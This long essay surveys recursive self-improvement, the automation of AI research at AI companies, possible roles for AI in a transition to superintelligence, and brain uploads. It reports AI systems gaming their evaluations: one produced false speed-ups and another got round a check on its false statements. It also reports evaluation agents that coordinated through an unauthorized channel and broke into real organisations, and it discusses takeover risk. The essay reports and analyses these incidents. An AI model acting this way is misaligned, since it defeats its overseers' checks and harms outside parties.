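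Many of these loops have trouble at the testing step, because a system that keeps whatever scores well may learn to raise the score without doing the task better. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that AIDE² produced false speed-ups, and that an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, got around a check meant to catch its false statements. Hidden tests help, but somebody has to write them, which becomes harder as the system becomes more capable than its testers.

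*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the research and finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further improvements. The studies do not yet establish unrestricted self-improvement or improvement that reliably accelerates.

### How much AI research AI now does

AI companies run a much larger and less tidy loop, in which people and AI systems work together on the next model. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which counts work that Claude leads under human supervision and uses ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

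The share of the work that AI does is different from how much it speeds up the whole. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*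 (September 2026) describes a paper by more than 20 researchers in which some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

AI that needs human supervision does not complete the loop in which AI improves AI. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in October that AI was writing most new code at several leading companies, but that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successor. They also complain that companies don't regularly report how much of their progress comes from AI-generated ideas.

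The amount of code is a poor guide to the amount of research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this increase into several standard economic models and found that coding agents alone must have made a researcher more than twice as productive. He assumed that the code was as good as before and no more verbose, which is far from certain, and he says that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

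### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on the whole loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Investigators spent 11 weeks examining the company's computing power, staffing and test scores, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The investigators measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

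Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tests have clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models, and not at unreleased ones, could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

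That jump is a reason not to credit AI with every gain. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model, quotes Anthropic as saying that it interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it criticised the company for relying on a staff survey, because people are bad at answering such questions accurately. A large gain for individuals is also compatible with a much smaller one for the company. If half of the work became 12 times as fast and the other half did not change, the work as a whole would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

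Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the findings harder to verify, but says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details could help other companies develop AI faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public. A report of rapid progress could help to sell them, though METR had the right to say what kind of evidence Anthropic had removed, and did so.

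METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. thezvi says a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. McCandlish interprets the report more cautiously, saying it found that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

A doubled pace does not show whether r is above 1. Anthropic could have reached it simply by giving more of the work to AI, and that speed-up runs out once AI is doing everything. Progress would then begin to slow if r were below 1, or keep accelerating if r were well above 1. To tell which is true, researchers would need to measure the pace after AI had taken over nearly all of the research, with the number of chips held constant, and no company has reached that point.

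## What early AI minds would do in the transition

"AI will lead humanity into a Singularity" can mean that AI systems do the research behind it, advise the people in charge, govern, or take humanity's place. Each role leaves people with less control than the one before, and an argument for one role does not also support the next.

### AI does the research

One role for early AI minds is to make discoveries, while people decide what to do with them. Arguments about self-improving AI assume that AI will play this role, and AI that worked on brain emulation would play it too. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, expects AI to take on this role soon. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) predicts much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He thinks that there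 could soon afterwards be billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything.

The AI would have to work for long stretches without correction. It would also need laboratories, money and permission, which people could still withhold. Someone might object that causing a change is different from leading it. Steam engines helped cause the Industrial Revolution but did not direct it, and an AI that only answered people's questions would not direct the transition either.

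But research also involves choosing which questions to pursue. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 possible experiments a week and submits its top 20 to a committee. The committee can reject any of the 20, but it never sees the other 980. Amodei expects AI to do more than propose experiments. The powerful AI he describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* can direct them, order materials and give people instructions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that in 2024 Amodei also imagined AI systems running research groups, with people taking orders from them. Such an AI would be leading its staff, even if a government could still close the laboratory.

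### AI advises and people decide

Amodei also describes AI as an aid to democracy in a November 2026 post, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. The AI would gather citizens' opinions, look for common ground and suggest compromises, while people would still make the political decisions. This works only if the advice is honest and people can question it. They also need other sources of advice, because a parliament whose members all consulted the same model would in effect have a single adviser.

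Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, drew complaints in 2025 when he acknowledged consulting AI. Some critics said they hadn't voted for ChatGPT, and an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) argued that voters never agreed to hand policy decisions to an opaque, privately developed tool. This would be a fair complaint about a leader who couldn't explain a policy without referring to the model's recommendation, but it is unfair to one who only wants a second opinion, since nobody votes for a prime minister's human advisers either.

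Advice also gets harder to refuse as it improves. A minister who wrongly overrules an adviser with a 99% success rate will probably lose their job. According to Mills, people who favour giving AI more authority cite self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. The comparison works when everyone agrees on the goal. A passenger chooses the destination, and nobody wants a crash. People disagree about political goals, so an adviser's success rate in politics depends on who decides which outcomes are good.

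### AI governs

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has made a detailed proposal for an AI that governs, which he calls an AI Nanny. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, imagines a system about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would be connected to surveillance systems around the world and would control a huge number of robots. Its makers would program it in advance with these goals and limits:

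- It must not change its goals or rapidly increase its own intelligence.
- It should help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity.
- It should stop people developing technology that would prevent it from doing its job.
- It should avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.
- It should listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals.
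- It must hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

An AI Nanny would lead humanity away from a Singularity, at least at first. In his 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel considers one version that would prevent a Singularity forever and another that would delay it until people understood how to make it go well. He presents the Nanny as one way Chalmers could be right that the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is a decision to stop.

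Goertzel argues that people can't halt technology, which lets ever smaller and less skilled groups do ever more damage. He expects governments to become less and less able to keep watch. He also thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that reliably brings about a good Singularity, and that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. That leaves a temporary guardian, an idea he doesn't much like. He compares it to government, which he also finds offensive but necessary.

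How AGI is built would affect whether this is possible. Goertzel expects little trouble in giving these goals to an AI whose designers had specified its goals explicitly. He thinks it might be much harder with an AI that closely copied the human brain, because its designers would understand less of how it worked. The same worry applies to today's trained networks.

According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for a superhuman AI that stays on humanity's side however much it improves itself. Goertzel replies that the hardest problem is keeping goals stable through radical self-improvement, which the Nanny would not undergo. But his reply doesn't address the risk that the original goals are slightly wrong, in which case the rule against changing them would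 preserve the mistake. Goertzel admits that the Nanny might also misunderstand its instruction to be open to correction.

The rule about majorities also has problems, because the Nanny itself would have to work out what people would think if they knew its plans, and a strong majority might approve of something terrible being done to a minority. Goertzel also accepts that either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they do now, or somebody would have to install the Nanny without asking everyone's permission. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves once the children have grown up, but this one would pass control to another AI rather than back to people. *First human upload as AI Nanny* also objects that Goertzel's design would itself be superintelligent and hard to control, and proposes giving the job to an uploaded human.

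### AI takes humanity's place

Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* presents intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. He expected them to outgrow people and carry on civilization alone, and he was cheerful about it.

Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, agrees that machines will probably make humanity obsolete and encourages people to see this as desirable. Goertzel lists de Garis's names for the competing camps. "Terrans" think that humanity's survival matters most. "Cosmists" ask why anyone should regret our disappearance if our successors are more intelligent and creative than we are, and perhaps more conscious and loving. "Cyborgists" hope to avoid the choice by merging with machines, for instance through uploading.

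De Garis thinks the cyborgists are mostly deluding themselves. He says the known laws of physics would in principle allow a grain of sand to do far more computing than the whole human race does now, so the human part of any merged mind would soon be irrelevant. This assumes that influence depends on the amount of computing, but the owner of a large company does a tiny fraction of its thinking and can still direct it. The owner relies on staff to follow instructions, however, and the machine part of a merged mind might not follow the human part's.

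The Cosmist view depends on the successors being worth passing the world on to. Nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness, so people could give way to systems that prove theorems and build cities without experiencing anything. Even if the machines were conscious and kind, people alive today would still have reasons to go on living. Children take over from parents who were going to die anyway, and being cleverer doesn't give them the right to push their parents out.

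### AI as a tool or a service

Eric Drexler questions whether advanced AI would have to be a mind at all. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes general intelligence as a growing collection of AI services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that produces bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in a bounded time. Translating a contract would be a service, while maximizing a company's profits indefinitely, by any available means, would be a job for an agent. Drexler thinks that developers will be able to build agents, but that progress won't depend on them. Some services could even improve AI by designing and testing others, without any single system needing plans of its own.

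The essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that Drexler overlooked foundation models, large networks that developers train once and then adapt to many jobs. Its author took his report to imply that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Drexler's review four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, maintains that his model fits reality quite well, although the technology differed from anything he had anticipated. Developers can sell a foundation model as a set of narrow services, but they also sell it as an agent because customers want software that will take on a whole project.

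Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, are more confident that people will stay in charge. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything without becoming anything like a separate species. They mean this as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from developing products and from the long period in which people and organisations adapt to them. A new model can appear in a month, but a hospital may need years to reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

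A reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This seems logically right, because a slow start doesn't show how capable the systems will become or whether people will still be able to check their work. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's advice could be good even if their prediction fails, because companies and governments can choose to keep people in charge of capable systems as well as weak ones.

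### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also make that choice and still lose control. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea of "gradual disempowerment", in which people can lose control even if no AI seizes power or wants it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts this with the sudden loss of control in older accounts of AI risk.

Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does more of the work, they need people less. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If it later got nearly all its revenue from a few AI companies, it would lose little revenue by neglecting its citizens and would have a strong reason to do what the companies want. The companies can also pay for media and lobbying, which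 makes it harder for citizens to change the law. As people lose economic influence, they therefore lose political influence too, and eventually they might have too little of either to reverse the process.

Competition could stop anyone from opting out, because a manager who checks every decision by an AI will be slower than a rival who doesn't. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls the expectation that AI will take control of governments and companies a "silent consensus" in the industry. In a Harvard lecture, he said that people share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball adapts the lecture in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) and notes that the views are his own.

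*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises two scenarios of this kind, one by Kulveit and colleagues and the other by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while humans gradually lose influence. That is a strong assumption, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote, strike and sue, and some politicians already want to restrict AI. Whether they succeed may depend on timing, since strikes work only while employers still need the workers.

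### Who would permit the first upload?

Suppose a dying woman asks to be the first human upload. Laboratories have emulated several mice and a monkey, all of which seemed to keep their memories. The scan will destroy her brain. The four roles distribute the decision differently:

| Role of AI | Who proposes the scan | Who checks the plan | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | AI, with the laboratory | An ethics committee and a regulator | The patient, the committee and the regulator |
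| Adviser | The laboratory | The committee, with AI's help | The patient, the committee and the regulator |
| Governor | The patient or the laboratory | The governing AI | The governing AI, and the patient if it respects her wishes |
| Successor | AI | AI, if anyone | Perhaps nobody |

If an AI does the research, the committee has a formal veto but may not understand the plan. If the same AI designed the scan, analysed the monkey and wrote the safety report, one mistaken assumption could affect all three. The committee could use a rival company's model to look for errors, or have people repeat the most important measurements.

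If AI advises the committee, one model might estimate a 90% chance that the scan will preserve the patient's memories, and another 60%. The committee would then have to find out why the estimates differ. It would also have to decide what chance is good enough. More accurate predictions can't settle that question, and the patient's own view of it should count heavily.

An AI Nanny might refuse to allow uploading even if the patient, the laboratory and every expert wanted to go ahead. Anyone could copy an upload and run it fast, so the Nanny might see uploading as a threat to its control. The patient could ask it to reconsider, but she would have no court to appeal to. An AI in the successor role would upload her only if it had some reason to want a human mind, and it might not need her consent.

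Gradual disempowerment could leave the committee in place while making it useless. The members might still vote, but if they had followed the AI's recommendation in the previous 5,000 cases, the hospital might no longer employ anyone able to read a brain scan. On paper this looks the same as the adviser role, so we need to know whether people ever refuse the AI's recommendations as well as who can.

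### What leading well would require

Any leader of the transition, human or machine, needs aims that people with different values can accept, even if those aims aren't their first choice. Curing disease probably qualifies, but replacing humanity with something cleverer does not, since most of the people affected would object.

Competence is the requirement AI is most likely to meet, and arguments for giving AI power usually rely on it. But competence at reaching goals makes bad goals more dangerous. It also makes mistakes harder to notice, so the need for correction grows as an AI leader becomes more competent. For this reason, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Even a perfectly aligned system, with exactly the aims its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

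People can correct a mistake only if they notice it and can act before the damage is permanent. They would therefore have to use animal experiments to correct most mistakes before the first human upload, though the laboratory could keep the scan and run it again with better update rules.

An authority is legitimate if the people affected by its decisions accept its right to make them. In a post reprinted by NDTV Profit, Amodei writes that supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He argues that even if this were true, it would not justify giving up self-determination, and that the same applies to government by AI. If he is right, greater competence could not give an AI Nanny the right to rule. It would be legitimate only if people chose it and could later dismiss it. Goertzel's design might let people choose it, but not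 dismiss it.

### Agents outside their authorization

The incidents of 2026 are evidence about correction. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

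People had set the task, so the agents weren't directing the transition in any broad sense, but for a few days nobody was directing the agents. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The incident also counts against relying on bounded tasks to keep AI a tool, because the evaluation was a bounded task and the agents went outside its bounds.

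Christiano says the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. It lacked the main escalations, since the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and hopes they will do better. That figure is his judgement, and one incident can't confirm it.

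Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. The incidents went back to April, but the company did not disclose them until the end of July.

### Who sets the pace

In September Amodei responded with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that, within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. He argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted outside evaluators inside each company with an employee's access, common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and coordination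 with other governments.

Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan. Employees of the leading AI companies also wrote an open letter about the pace of frontier AI development, though their employers decide that pace.

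President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that AI companies probably won't restrain themselves, because commercial rivals rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An elected president's participation gives the accord some legitimacy, but the companies can violate it without breaking any law.

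OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. It says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds that companies could pass only after showing they had adequate safeguards. It suggests measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity can rank models, but it doesn't directly measure how far a model exceeds a person, which is what OpenAI wants to limit.

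The work sped up despite the calls for restraint. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this with Amodei's appeal.

Later that month, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of self-improvement and control the pace of the most advanced AI. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in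 research to make later models more capable. Amodei said the wait could get longer, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The 14-day wait would hardly slow progress by itself, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model made research 20% faster, 14 days of work with the previous model would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so researchers would lose about 2.3 days by waiting. If it doubled their speed, they would lose seven days. The wait is more useful as time to examine the new model before it helps build another one.

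The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with much of the proposed legislation but criticises the strategy behind it. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, by also racing to build superintelligence, encourages rivals to do the same. So far, a few executives have largely set the pace of AI development, and competition limits how far any of them will slow down alone.

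### The dispute over a handover

In November 2026 these executives also publicly debated whether AI should eventually take control. Mills, citing unnamed sources, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Musk repeated his prediction that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors".

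Amodei called it absurd to say that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that Amodei was distinguishing between machines governing people and machines doing more work by themselves. Amodei opposes the first and has mixed views on the second. He says AI that designs cancer drugs could save many lives, but AI that builds its own successors without supervision might improve faster than people could control.

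The distinction explains some of his earlier remarks. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which could just mean letting it drive cars. The distinction fits less well with a 2024 remark that Mills also cites, in which he suggested an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward. Distributing resources would be a large part of governing, although he offered this only as one possible future and said that the AI might derive its judgements from human values. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, relies more on statements by other Anthropic leaders, which he finds much more explicit.

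Some people in the industry accept a handover because they expect something worse. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who does not want a benevolent AI to rule humanity but sees no other outcome once superintelligence exists, and who fears even more that everyone will die. According to Williams, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but this is one observer's impression and no survey supports it.

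In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz thinks that most AI companies dislike the idea of a handover but have no better plan. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and stay ahead of any that turn out to be misaligned. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Not building superintelligent AI is the only alternative Mowshowitz sees that is no worse than a handover.

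Companies would have to decide in advance how much of the work on new models to reserve for humans. Amodei says he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build a series of frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that he has not said where the limit should be. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that each new version of Claude speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September.

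## What the order of arrival would change

People who fear losing control of AI sometimes wish that uploads would come first, because an upload would at least start with a human mind. But uploads could also do jobs and copy themselves. If AI came first, uploads would enter a world where machines already did most mental work at lower cost. The order would therefore affect people's incomes and their reasons for uploading, as well as their safety.

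### An economy of copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that uploading would arrive before anyone could design human-level AI. Employers would then still need human minds, which uploads could provide.

In his example, someone offers to pay for a copy of a contract lawyer who has become an upload. The copy would start without her possessions, spouse or job, but it would already know contract law and could earn a living at once. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy could even borrow the money for its own hardware and repay it from its earnings.

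Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hardware costs $10 an hour, the lawyer thinks a life on $12 an hour is worth living, and contract lawyers earn $100. She can keep copying herself to accept offers until the wage falls to $12. Lawyers who won't work for that lose their jobs, and many of those who remain are copies of her. A few willing uploads would be enough to push wages down, even if most hated copying themselves. The argument, as quoted by Econlib, assumes only that enough uploads will copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another.

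Copying would also change which values were common. Hanson expected lenders to look for capable people who would enjoy life even when it was hard, because their copies would be most likely to repay their loans. Within a few rounds of copying, such people would make up most of the population. Few of them would raise children, since a copy of a trained adult can start work immediately.

*The Age of Em* describes this in much more detail. Once there are competing ems of about 1,000 people, and developers have found about 1,000 useful ways to adjust them, wages fall to no more than about four times the cost of renting the hardware. Short-lived copies called "spurs" do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur retires or ends at the end of it. Hanson expects ems to see a spur's ending as choosing not to remember an afternoon, rather than as a death.

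An em economy would grow very fast because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. Today a company can get more machines within months, but a new worker takes about two decades to grow up. Hanson estimates that the em economy would double every few weeks, based on how long a factory takes to produce its own mass in goods.

He also argues from history. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he says that the foraging economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 1,000, and the industrial economy every 15. Farming therefore made growth 250 times as fast, and industry made it about 67 times as fast again. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between 3 and 12 weeks. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year.

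Two past jumps are very little evidence about the size of a third. The argument from factories is better because it gives a mechanism, but mines and power stations would have to grow as fast as the factories they supply.

Ordinary people would lose their wages in this world, though Hanson thinks nearly everyone could still end up richer. Total wealth would rise, and people who owned shares in the companies that lent to uploads would receive part of it. People with only their labor to sell would get nothing unless a government stepped in. Hanson recommends taxing uploads and copies rather than banning them, but admits that governments often miss deals that would leave everyone better off. He warns that a ban would probably only delay uploading until computers were faster, which would make the change more sudden.

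### Doubts about Hanson's ems

Hanson predicts how ems will live largely from how people live, since ems are copies of people. Econlib (2016) objects that employers would choose to copy a tiny and very unusual group of humble workaholics who had little personal life and served without complaint. A world run by millions of their copies might look much like a world run by AI, and ordinary human behaviour would be a poor guide to it. Hanson partly allows for this, since he expects ems to be unusually smart and hard-working. The objection is stronger against his predictions about romance, religion and friendship than against those about wages, which rely mainly on supply and demand.

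A review of *The Age of Em* raises the question of whether wages would settle 1% or 50% above subsistence. Hanson argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from enslaving ems, because a slave owner saves only the difference between the wage and the cost of the hardware. If wages were 1% above that cost, the owner would save about 1% of the wage. If they were 50% above it, the owner would save a third. At four times the cost, the top of Hanson's range, the owner would save three-quarters, which would make slavery well worthwhile.

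The same review points out that a small adjustment to an emulated brain might produce a mind more intelligent than any human. Hanson assumes the brain is too poorly understood for this. If he is wrong, the em economy could end almost as soon as it begins, because he expects many of his conclusions to stop holding once people can redesign minds or build human-level AI.

### The safety case for uploads first

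Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon, who study the risks of AI, have suggested that uploads could help people survive the arrival of AGI. *Whole Brain Emulation as a Building Block for AGI* (John, 2016) describes their idea of uploading researchers who take the danger seriously and having them solve the safety problems before anyone builds AGI. The argument's premise is that the present situation can't last and that the world will end up in one of four stable states: permanent totalitarian rule, a controlled intelligence explosion, an uncontrolled one, or human extinction. Uploads would be a temporary stage on the way, so they are worth having if they make the better outcomes more likely.

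Eth gives several reasons to think uploads would be safer than an AI built from scratch. Developers would have to give such an AI values such as fairness, whereas an upload would already have the original person's values. Psychologists and psychiatrists know something about recognising dangerous people and could screen uploads. A human-level upload would not be especially powerful, since billions of human-level minds already exist and none has taken over the world. The brain's tangled design would also make it hard for an upload to improve itself quickly, which would give people more time to stop a dangerous one.

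Eth made this case in 2017. Language models have since learned a great deal about human values from text, so describing fairness to a machine now looks easier. But a system can represent what people value without having it as a goal, and uploads would still have an advantage there.

Chalmers also puts "Human-based AI first (if possible)" at the top of his list of maxims for handling an intelligence explosion. Uploads would inherit human failings, but people understand those fairly well. He added the condition in brackets because he thought it unrealistic to hold back every other kind of AI research.

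The safety case depends on who gets uploaded. Eth expects the public to want unusually ethical people, at least while the technology is new, but employers in Hanson's scenario would want profitable ones. These uploads might be careful and law-abiding, as Hanson predicts, but they would live in a fiercely competitive economy, where Eth concedes that companies might treat safeguards on AI as a luxury. John asks whose brain could be good enough, since everyone's reasoning has flaws.

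How much uploads could help also depends on their speed. Eth uses Hanson's estimate that uploads might typically think about 1,000 times as fast as people. At that speed, a team of uploads could do a century of work on AI safety in about five weeks. On today's chips, a detailed upload might reach only about five times human speed, so the same work would take 20 years.

The limit comes from the need to keep thousands of chips synchronized. The program updates the neurons 10,000 times for each second that the upload experiences, so at five times human speed it has 20 microseconds for each update. Calculating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds. At ten times human speed, each update would have to finish in 10 microseconds, less than that calculation alone takes, so more chips would be needed. Hardware designed for the purpose might be much faster. Without it, a team of uploaded researchers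 would have little advantage over living ones except that it could grow by copying.

### What could go wrong on the way to uploads

Brain research might help companies build neuromorphic AI before anyone completed an upload. Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI more dangerous than either uploads or AI designed from scratch. Eth draws the reasoning as a J-shaped curve. As AI becomes more like a brain, safety falls at first, because the design is messier and it is harder to give the AI the right values. Safety rises again only when the copy is close enough to include human safeguards such as compassion.

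Some opponents of emulation research conclude that it does more harm than good unless it succeeds completely, because AI companies could use each partial result, such as a model of how a neuron changes over several hours, long before anyone could copy a person. A secret project might avoid this, but it would have to employ many specialists and stay secret for many years. Researchers might also use machine learning to fill the gaps in a brain model. Training finds whatever works, whether or not the human brain does it that way, so the result could be very capable but only partly human.

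How much this matters depends on how much AI researchers can still learn from the brain. In one rough calculation, neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress, and $100 million would pay for about 7% of a year's relevant brain research. Multiplying the two gives 0.2% of a year, so by this estimate spending the money on emulation would bring AGI forward by less than a day. Opponents can answer that neuroscience has contributed little because it has made little progress so far, and that an emulation project close to success would produce much more that others could use.

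Both sides could be right, since the danger may depend on which aspect of the brain researchers study first. A wiring map mostly records what a brain has learned and reveals much less about how it learns. Maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which help to produce social instincts, might even help developers build something like compassion into an AI. The rules by which a brain learns are more worrying, and an upload needs them.

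A finished upload could also become less trustworthy over time. It would live in circumstances no human has faced, and small errors in its update rules could affect its judgement. Each time it altered its own mind, it might change its values by accident. Chalmers adds that even a perfect copy, with the ordinary human wish to survive, might come to care more about other uploads than about biological people.

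Uploads could also be stolen. Hanson warned that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working as slaves. Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that the risk depends heavily on whether people can protect their computers from theft. They also think uploading would generally be safer if it came sooner, because computers would then be slower and its effects more gradual.

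### Two transitions instead of one

Even if uploading went well, somebody would probably later build AI without the limits of the brain's design, and that AI would eventually be more powerful than any upload. Eth reports Bostrom's argument that humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions. If AI came first and went well, it could help people handle the arrival of uploads, so they would face only one dangerous transition.

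Eth agrees that the later change, from uploads to AI, would probably be the more dangerous one. He replies that uploads would be better than biological people at getting through it. The disagreement is therefore about amounts. If a is the risk of catastrophe when AI comes first, u the risk from the upload transition, and q the risk from AI once uploads exist, then uploads first is safer only if

u + (1 − u)q < a, which means q < (a − u)/(1 − u)

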